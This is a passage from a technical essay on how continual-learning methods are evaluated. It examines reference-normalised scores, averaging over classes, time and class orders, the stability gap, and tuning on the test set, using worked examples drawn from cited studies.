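The divisor also has to come from the new task, as it does in the chest-scan scores of Elskhawy and colleagues. In the two-modality experiments, using the base-set reference would divide accuracy on sounds by offline accuracy on birds, and accuracy on birds by offline accuracy on sounds. EWC would then score 0.59 on the sounds and 1.28 on the birds. Mundt and colleagues describe all three scores as normalised quantities between 0 and 1. Their formula leaves Ω_new undivided, so it is a plain accuracy and the only one of the three that always stays in that range.

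### When the reference itself fails

A score that divides by a reference model's accuracy is only as reliable as that model. Pfülb and Gepperth (2019), in *A Comprehensive, Application-Oriented Study of Catastrophic Forgetting in DNNs*, trained small networks on nine image data sets of ten classes each, split into two tasks. The second task added five classes to the first five, added one class to the first nine, or repeated all ten with the pixels shuffled. For each case they also trained the same kind of network on both tasks together, and divided the incrementally trained network's accuracy by this network's accuracy to get Ω_all.

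On shuffled images of handwritten Devanagari letters, a convolutional network reached about 95% after learning the two tasks in sequence. The jointly trained reference network reached 12%, where chance is 10%, so Ω_all was 8.11. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, reference accuracies of 20% produced scores of 3.31 and 4.25. Pfülb and Gepperth conclude that Ω_all is not meaningful when the reference is at chance level, since a small fluctuation is then enough to exceed it. The Devanagari result looks like more than a fluctuation, because joint training seems to have failed outright where sequential training worked.

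A reader can at least see that a score of 8.11 is suspect, but a misleading score can also look normal. On SVHN, with five classes added to five, the convolutional network got 20% accuracy whether trained in sequence or jointly, for an Ω_all of 0.99. Another network got 40% in sequence and 77% jointly, for an Ω_all of 0.52. The ratio alone makes the first network look nearly perfect and far better than the second, even though it is at chance level and half as accurate.

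These networks each had their own reference, which can distort a comparison even above chance. On CIFAR-10, again with five classes added to five, EWC reached 32% and a plain network 30%. Trained jointly, EWC reached only 35% and the plain network 50%, so their ratios were 0.91 and 0.59. Dividing 32% and 30% by the same 50% would give 0.64 and 0.60. *Overcoming the Stability Gap in Continual Learning* (2023) argues for a single jointly trained model as the reference for all methods, because their scores are not comparable without one. A method's own reference is still useful for measuring how much that design loses by learning in sequence.

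Subtracting the reference instead of dividing by it prevents extremely large scores. The speech-recognition benchmark *NIRANTAR* (2025) measures how well a model learns new data as its error rate minus that of a model trained jointly on all the data so far. But a learner at chance would still get a perfect score if the reference were also at chance. The simplest safeguard is to print the reference's accuracy beside every ratio. Pfülb and Gepperth also suggest combining the ratio with the raw accuracy.

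### The price of a reference at every step

The per-step reference is the most consistent of the three because a learner that matches offline training scores 1 regardless of the number of classes. It also adjusts for easy or hard tasks that come early. *Selective Replay Enhances Learning in Online Continual Analogical Reasoning* (2021) uses it to make results comparable across task orders.

The drawback is the extra training for the offline models. In the worked example, the learner trains once on each of the 100 classes. The offline models for the five later tests train on 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 classes, which is four times as much data. In the one-class design on CUB-200, the 100 offline models would train on 75 times as much data as the learner. This is practical when the backbone is frozen and only a small classifier needs retraining, but not for a large network. Each offline model also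 needs its own tuning, since settings chosen for 200 species may work poorly for 101, and a poorly tuned offline model inflates the learner's score.

Elskhawy and colleagues used a method that takes less compute. They trained one offline model on all the data and, at each step, averaged its scores over only the organs seen so far. For classification, researchers would have to restrict the offline model's answers to the classes seen so far. If it could still choose among all 100 classes while the learner chose among 60, the result would be close to the all-data reference. Even with the restriction, its backbone has learned from later classes, so the standard may be slightly too high in the early tests.

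For language models, training a new reference at every step can take far more data than the incremental learner uses. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) updated models of up to 3 billion parameters on 114 monthly snapshots of the web, using 220 or 440 billion tokens (pieces of text) per run. For comparison, it also trained seven models from scratch, about one every two years, which together took 1.16 trillion tokens. Under the same rules, a new reference for every month would have taken about 19 trillion tokens, some 85 times as many as the 220-billion-token run.

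Li and colleagues compared continually updated models each month with the most recently retrained model, and some of them did better. This doesn't prove that they beat offline training, because the retrained model could be up to two years old and was not trained on the newest data. Infrequent retraining makes this reference easier to beat just before each retraining.

### When no offline model can be trained

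Some systems have no offline counterpart. A language-model agent can learn by keeping notes or past conversations while its weights stay fixed, so there is no training set to present all at once. Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested such agents on six series of related problems. In one, the agent answers 40 questions about an unfamiliar database and can reuse what it found out about the layout. They score agents in two ways:

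normalised gain = (r − r_own) / (r_max − r_own)

normalised reward = (r − r_ext) / (r_max − r_ext)

Here r is the agent's average score with memory, r_own is its score when it starts every problem from scratch, r_ext is the score of a fixed model (GPT-5.4) without memory, and r_max is the highest possible score.

The choice of reference also affects how agents rank. Of 12 agents, one that kept a notepad and ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 came tenth by reward (3.5%) and sixth by gain (18.2%). The same design on GPT-5.4 came sixth by reward (8.0%) and eleventh by gain (7.8%). The Sonnet agent benefited more from its notes but started from a lower level. Only the gap in gain is well outside the margins of error.

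An agent that learns nothing from experience has a normalised gain of 0, regardless of its ability. A perfect learner, however, would usually fall short of r_max, because it has to attempt the first few problems before it has learned anything. Asawa and colleagues also acknowledge that many of their tasks have no clearly defined optimal learning algorithm. The best gain in their comparison, 25.4%, therefore does not mean that the agent missed three quarters of what it could have learned.

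Philip, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Routed Continual Learning*, mixed 301 of these problems with 97 customer-service conversations. They report both kinds of score and warn that their normalised scores are not strictly comparable with earlier ones. Their results also show how much the reward depends on the model's underlying ability. Claude Opus 5 scored 0.178 with no memory, while Gemini 3.7 Flash scored 0.213 with their full system, which sorts past experience into separate memories and picks one for each problem.

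Philip and colleagues also ran a version that knew which series each problem came from and used a memory assigned in advance. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.478 this way and 0.464 when the system had to choose the memory itself. For Gemini 3.7 Flash, the scores were 0.284 and 0.213. Like the oracle in FearNet, this version shows how much a system loses at one step, here choosing the memory, and it needs no retraining. A better assignment of memories might score higher, so this version does not give an upper limit on learning.

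Developers who can fine-tune a large pre-trained model but not retrain it can do something similar. They can test the model before any new training to get the floor, and fine-tune a separate copy on each new task alone to get a standard for new-task accuracy. Neither replaces an offline reference for overall accuracy, so it is best to report that score without dividing it by a reference.

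## How averaging over classes, time and class orders can mislead

Most papers that report no reference give the mean-per-class accuracy after each task, the mean of those accuracies, and that mean averaged over a few runs with different class orders. The last figure therefore averages over classes, time and class orders, and each average can hide something that a user of the model would care about.

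### Small classes and equal weights

Each species in CUB-200 has between 11 and 30 test images, so a single image changes its accuracy by 3.3 to 9.1 points. This matters most in the one-class design of Kemker and colleagues, where each new-task accuracy comes from one species. If a model's true accuracy on a species is 60%, the standard error of its measured accuracy is √(0.6 × 0.4 / n), where n is the number of test images. That is about 15 points for 11 images and 9 points for 30, so a fall from 65% on one species to 50% on the next may be due to chance. At the same true accuracy, the standard error is 6 to 8 points for the sound classes in AudioSet, which have 43 to 62 test clips each, and 1.5 points for the digits in MNIST, which have around 1,000 test images each.

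Averaging over 100 added species largely cancels the chance errors, and the standard error of the mean is about 0.9 points. Ω_new is therefore much steadier than the individual values it averages, at least when there are many later tasks. A single point on the curve, or a new-task score from a handful of small classes, is too noisy to support strong conclusions.

Mean-per-class accuracy also gives an image of the smallest species 2.7 times the weight of an image of the largest. Like the weights in overall accuracy, these need not match what users will send. Accuracy in use is

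q_1 × a_1 + … + q_C × a_C

where a_c is the accuracy on class c and q_c is the share of users' images that show that class. Suppose 20 of 200 species make up 90% of the photographs that people take. Model A gets 90% on the common species and 60% on the rare ones, while model B gets 60% and 70%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Mean-per-class accuracy | 63% | 69% |
| Accuracy in use | 87% | 61% |

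Model B scores 6 points higher on the benchmark but 26 points lower in practice. It can also be right to give rare classes more weight than their frequency would, for example if they are poisonous mushrooms.

### Early classes count many times

A curve of overall accuracy can fall without any forgetting, as the offline reference did in the earlier example. The mean of the curve adds a distortion of its own, because it does not weight all tasks alike. With equal tasks, each task makes up 1/t of the test images after task t. The first task enters every test and the last enters only one, so in average incremental accuracy over T tasks, task i has a total weight of

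(1/i + 1/(i+1) + … + 1/T) / T

For ten tasks, this gives the first task 29.3% of the weight, the second 19.3%, the fifth 8.5% and the tenth 1.0%. In final accuracy, each has 10%. A method that fails completely on the last task loses at most one point of average incremental accuracy. (A large base set adds to the imbalance.)

Accuracy averaged over time also depends on how many tasks the new classes arrive in and on whether the test after the base set counts. Learner 1 from the Ω examples keeps 80% accuracy on 50 base classes and learns nothing from 50 more, so it always ends at 40%, but its average changes with both choices.

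| Later tasks | 1 | 5 | 10 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average without the base-set test | 40.0% | 51.7% | 53.5% | 55.1% |
| Average with the base-set test | 60.0% | 56.4% | 55.9% | 55.5% |

Splitting the new classes into smaller tasks seems to improve the learner in the first row and make it worse in the second. Both rows approach 80% × ln 2, or 55.5%, as the tasks become smaller. The first row corresponds to Ω_all before division and the second to average incremental accuracy, so two metrics that look alike can differ by 20 points on the same experiment. A real learner's accuracies would also change with the number of tasks, usually for the worse, since it can forget at each switch. The difference between an average from a five-task benchmark and one from a 50-task benchmark therefore mixes the effect of averaging with the change in the learner's accuracies.

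Averaging over time also hides how accuracy changes as tasks are added. A model with accuracies of 90, 70, 50 and 30% after each of four tasks has a mean of 60%, and so does a model that stays at 60%. The first loses 20 points per task and now gives half as many right answers as the second, so the second is the better choice for someone who plans to add a fifth task.

Average incremental accuracy is a plain mean, so it treats the stretches between tests as equally long. If a robot has 90% accuracy for a month, 70% for a month and then 50% for ten months, its average incremental accuracy is 70%, but its accuracy averaged over the year is 55%.

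### What happens between two tests

In *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning*, De Lange, van de Ven and Tuytelaars (2022) tested networks after every training step instead of after every task. When a new task began, accuracy on the old tasks dropped sharply within a few steps, then partly recovered before the usual test at the end of the task. They named this temporary loss the stability gap. They found it in networks trained with replay, distillation and penalties on weight changes, and in class-, task- and domain-incremental tests.

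To put a number on it, they defined two measures. Minimum accuracy takes the lowest accuracy on each old task at any test since the model finished learning it, and averages these lows over the old tasks. Worst-case accuracy combines that figure with the accuracy on the current task. After k tasks,

worst-case accuracy = (1/k) × accuracy on task k + (1 − 1/k) × minimum accuracy

Here is an invented example with three tasks:

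| | Right after learning | Lowest since then | At the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task 1 | 90% | 20% | 75% |
| Task 2 | 85% | 40% | 70% |
| Task 3 | 85% | | 85% |

The mean of the final accuracies is 76.7%. Minimum accuracy is (20 + 40) / 2 = 30%, and worst-case accuracy is 85/3 + (2/3) × 30 = 48.3%.

De Lange and colleagues trained a network with replay on miniImageNet, split into 20 tasks of five classes. Average final accuracy was 32.9%, worst-case accuracy 4.1% and minimum accuracy 0.5%. From these figures, the network must have finished with roughly 73% accuracy on the newest task and an average of 31% on the old ones. But its accuracy on nearly every old task had been close to zero at some point after it learned that task.

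Minimum accuracy depends on how often researchers test the model. With a test every 1,000 training steps, it was 3.6% in this experiment instead of 0.5%. Adding tests can lower the minimum but never raise it, and the lowest of many noisy measurements tends to be below the true low point. Minimum accuracies are therefore comparable only between experiments with the same test interval and similar numbers of test images. Accuracy on different tasks may also reach its lowest point at different times, so the model may never have been as bad on all of them at once as the minimum suggests.

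Rodriguez-Garcia, Ghosh and Ramaswamy (2025), in *Dynamic gain neuromodulation attenuates stability gaps during continual joint training*, stress that the gap persists even when the network trains on all the old data along with the new, so storing too few old images cannot be the only cause. They attribute it to the path that training takes through the possible weights. The update rule for the head suggests one reason. Each training step is proportional to the error p_k − y_k, which is almost zero on old images that the network already classifies confidently. These images therefore have little effect on the weights until training on the new images has made the network's predictions for them worse.

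The same pattern appears when an agent learns from rewards. In *The Stability Gap in Continual Reinforcement Learning*, Pusch, Sabatelli and van de Ven (2026) used two simple control problems, including balancing a pole on a cart. They made three tasks from each problem, each with a different scrambling of the numbers that describe the system's state. The agents kept practising all earlier tasks in equal proportion, and the researchers tested them every 15 steps after a switch. With all four learning algorithms, performance on an earlier task dropped sharply after at least one switch, then recovered partly or fully.

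They also tested agents whose weights were a blend of those from before and after a task. For two of the four algorithms, the blended agents did almost as well on the first task as the agents from before and after, even though performance on it had become much worse during training. So there was a path between the two sets of weights that avoided this drop, but training did not follow it.

The stability gap matters when people use a model while it is still learning. A company that trains a copy in the background and releases it only after testing never exposes its users to the gap, but a robot that learns while it works has to act while its accuracy is reduced. De Lange and colleagues also warn that an attacker who controls the incoming data could trigger the drop on purpose. *Replay in the Silent Degrees of Freedom* (2026) compares training schedules for a learner that has to act while it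 learns. With a schedule that repaired old tasks only in a separate offline phase, the stability gap was 38 points, and the learner classified 87.6% of incoming examples correctly before training on them. The paper's own system, which needs no offline phase, had a gap of 1.5 points and classified 97.7% correctly.

Even these measures can rank methods differently. The replay method DER++, run on the same schedule as that system, had a worst-case accuracy 6.5 points higher but classified slightly fewer incoming examples correctly (97.0%).

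A model that never learned much can score well on forgetting but not on worst-case accuracy. For this reason, *ARROW* (Alyahya, Al Siyabi and colleagues, 2026) reports both measures for agents that learned six Atari games in a row.

### Which classes come first

De Lange and colleagues found that the stability gap grows when consecutive tasks are less alike. Accuracy after the last task also depends on the order of the classes, but most papers sample only three to five orders. A hundred classes split into ten tasks can arrive in about 10^92 orders.

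In *The Lie of the Average*, Lai, Zhou and colleagues (2025) used a problem small enough to try every class order. They split six classes into three tasks of two, which allows 6! / (2!)³ = 90 orders, and ran several methods on all of them. They then compared the full range of final accuracies with the range from three randomly drawn orders, the sample that many papers use. The table shows some of the results for six classes of CIFAR-100. L2P and RanPAC start from a pre-trained network, and EWC and DER do not.

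| Method | Range over all 90 orders | Range over three random orders |
|---|---|---|
| EWC | 12.5% to 39.0% | 26.2% to 27.5% |
| DER | 16.8% to 45.5% | 24.2% to 34.2% |
| L2P | 71.8% to 92.5% | 83.8% to 87.3% |
| RanPAC | 98.5% to 98.8% | 98.7% to 98.8% |

EWC's accuracy varies by only about a point across the three random class orders, but by more than 26 points across the full set of orders. EWC's worst case is better than DER's in the three orders but worse in the full set. The accuracy of RanPAC, which compares images with stored summaries of each class, hardly depends on the order.

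The mean over randomly drawn class orders is correct on average, although a single estimate can be far off. Lai and colleagues' claim that the usual estimates are biased is therefore too strong for the mean. But when many papers use the same three seeds, they repeat the same error, so it doesn't cancel out. The estimate of the spread, however, is biased. Lai and colleagues give the usual formula, which divides the sum of the squared deviations by three. For normally distributed data, the resulting standard deviation averages only about 72% of the true value.

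Their alternative, EDGE, also uses three orders, but only one is random. It chooses the other two by class similarity, which it measures by comparing the CLIP text features of the class names. The hard order puts similar classes, such as apples and pears, in the same task, so that consecutive tasks have little in common. The easy order spreads similar classes over different tasks.

On CUB-200, L2P's final accuracy ranged from 66.2% to 68.6% across the three random orders and from 59.8% to 76.0% under EDGE. In a separate check, Lai and colleagues ran L2P on 600 random orders. Only six gave lower accuracy than EDGE's hard order (58.5%), and none gave higher accuracy than its easy order (72.3%).

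EDGE is good at finding the ends of the range, but it can miss them. For DER in the six-class experiment, its lowest accuracy was 26.4%, while the true minimum was 16.8%. The standard deviation of three orders, whether chosen by EDGE or at random, is a poor measure of how much accuracy typically varies between orders. If the 600 accuracies roughly follow a bell curve, their standard deviation is under 3 points, but the three EDGE orders give 6.7 points and the three random ones give 1.0. EDGE also depends on informative class names. For two sets of medical images, similarity between the names matched similarity between the images only modestly until Lai and colleagues replaced the names with short visual descriptions.

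A hard order that comes up only once in a hundred random draws still matters, because real classes don't arrive at random. A shop that adds a range of similar products at once is closer to the hard order than a random draw would be. Class order can therefore affect which method to choose. On CUB-200, accuracy under EDGE ranged from 87.7% to 90.2% for MOS and from 89.3% to 89.9% for RanPAC, so MOS has the higher best case but RanPAC has the higher worst case.

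A check that takes less compute is to run one order forwards and backwards, as Alyahya and colleagues did with their games. They describe the two as bracketing the possible orders. However, a reversed order is exactly as hard as the original by Lai and colleagues' similarity measure, because every task keeps the same neighbours. The check shows whether it matters which tasks come first, but gives little information about which tasks should follow each other. Alyahya and colleagues acknowledge that a larger set of random orders would be more rigorous.

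Researchers who compare two methods should run both on the same class orders and report the differences. Suppose method A scores 60, 66, 70, 63 and 71% on five orders and method B scores 58, 64, 69, 61 and 68%. A scores higher on every order, by 2 points on average, and the differences have a standard deviation of only 0.7 points. Reporting only each method's mean and standard deviation would make this look like a tie, because the means are 66% and 64%, each with a standard deviation of 4.6 points.

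### Tuning on the test

Every method has settings to choose, such as the learning rate, the number of passes through the data and the strength of a penalty. Researchers usually train on the complete sequence of tasks with many settings, keep the best, and report its score on the same sequence. Cha and Cho (2024), in *Hyperparameters in Continual Learning*, object that someone who deploys an incremental learner cannot do this, because the later tasks do not exist yet. They also object that the best settings may suit only that sequence, in which case the score overstates how well the method would do on another.

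The best of many noisy scores is too high on average. If 30 settings were equally good and the noise in each score had a standard deviation of 0.6 points, the best score would be about 1.2 points too high. Many published differences between methods are no larger than that.

Many researchers tune their models directly on the test images. Kemker and colleagues optimised the settings of all their models for their own benchmarks. For some models, they also used test accuracy to decide when to stop training, as the original designers had done.

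Cha and Cho propose two phases that use different data. In the first, they try 30 random combinations of settings on one data set, running each with five class orders, and keep the most accurate one. In the second, they apply it unchanged to another data set with the same number of tasks and classes per task, again with five orders. They ran more than 8,000 experiments this way.

The table shows one of them, with ten equal tasks. The tuning data were 100 ImageNet classes and the new data were 100 others. WA, BiC and PODNet are older methods, and FOSTER and MEMO are newer ones whose papers had reported better results than DER. Each cell gives final accuracy, then average incremental accuracy.

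| Method | Tuning classes | New classes |
|---|---|---|
| BiC | 54.2% / 67.3% | 58.8% / 71.8% |
| WA | 54.7% / 69.5% | 59.9% / 72.9% |
| PODNet | 55.4% / 68.7% | 57.5% / 71.8% |
| DER | 63.3% / 72.9% | 70.2% / 77.1% |
| FOSTER | 58.4% / 72.0% | 61.5% / 68.4% |
| MEMO | 57.9% / 71.3% | 61.9% / 71.4% |

FOSTER and MEMO have higher average incremental accuracy than the three older methods on the tuning classes but lower on the new classes, so Cha and Cho conclude that the newer methods do not generalise well. This conclusion holds only for average incremental accuracy. In final accuracy on the new classes, FOSTER and MEMO still lead all three older methods by 1.6 to 4.5 points. MEMO's deficit in the average is also small compared with its variation between class orders, which has a standard deviation of 2.2 points. The table better supports the narrower finding that neither newer method beats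 DER.

The evidence that tuning matters is clearer for methods with pre-trained backbones. Cha and Cho tested EASE on 100 classes of ImageNet-R in ten tasks. Its final accuracy was 78.3% with settings tuned on the other 100 classes of the same data set, and 63.4% with settings tuned on bird images. RanPAC scored 80.7% and 80.4% with the same two tunings. A paper that tuned and tested both methods on ImageNet-R would therefore report a gap of about two points, but a user with unfamiliar data could see a gap of 17.

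RanPAC also has a weakness, which averaging over time nearly hides. With settings tuned on ImageNet-R, it learned ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that image classifiers often get wrong, in 20 tasks. Over five class orders, its final accuracy averaged 38.5% with a standard deviation of 31.1 points, while its average incremental accuracy was 67.7% with a standard deviation of only 3.4. Three runs that ended near 64% and two that ended near zero would give almost exactly that mean and standard deviation for final accuracy, and no run would have ended near 38.5%. If accuracy collapsed only at the last test, the average over 20 tests would fall by only about three points.

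Averages can also leave out failed runs. Training with BEEF, another recent method, broke down for some random seeds. Cha and Cho report this and leave its scores blank, but a paper that averaged only the successful runs without saying so would make the method look reliable.

Cha and Cho's protocol assumes that developers can predict the number and size of future tasks, and they have applied it only to class-incremental learning where the model can pass over each task's data many times. Tuning on the test sequence can be reasonable when the claim is about a weakness. De Lange and colleagues gave replay the settings with the best final accuracy on their evaluation data, so that poor tuning could not explain the stability gap. Pusch and colleagues took a middle course, choosing learning rates on 10 random seeds and running the experiments on 50 new ones, each with newly scrambled tasks.

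### What to print beside the average

For a reader to check an average or replace its weights, a paper needs to supply:

- the accuracy on each task after every stage of training, or at least on the base set, the newest task and the tasks in between, with the number of test images per class
- the weights, meaning whether images, classes or tasks count equally
- the number and size of the tasks, and whether the average includes the test after the base set
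- the class orders, how the researchers chose them, and each method's result on each order
- the spread, with its formula, the lowest result and the number of failed runs
- the data used for tuning, the number of settings tried and the score that decided between them
- the interval between tests, if the model has to work while it learns

Most of this needs no extra training. The accuracy matrix requires only more testing, and the results for single orders already exist before they are averaged. Extra orders and separate tuning data do require more training. The two-phase protocol takes 150 training runs to tune one method and five more for each new data set, and Cha and Cho call for something more efficient. When that is too much computation, researchers can fix the settings in advance, for instance by taking them from an earlier paper on other data, and use the saved runs to test more class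 orders.
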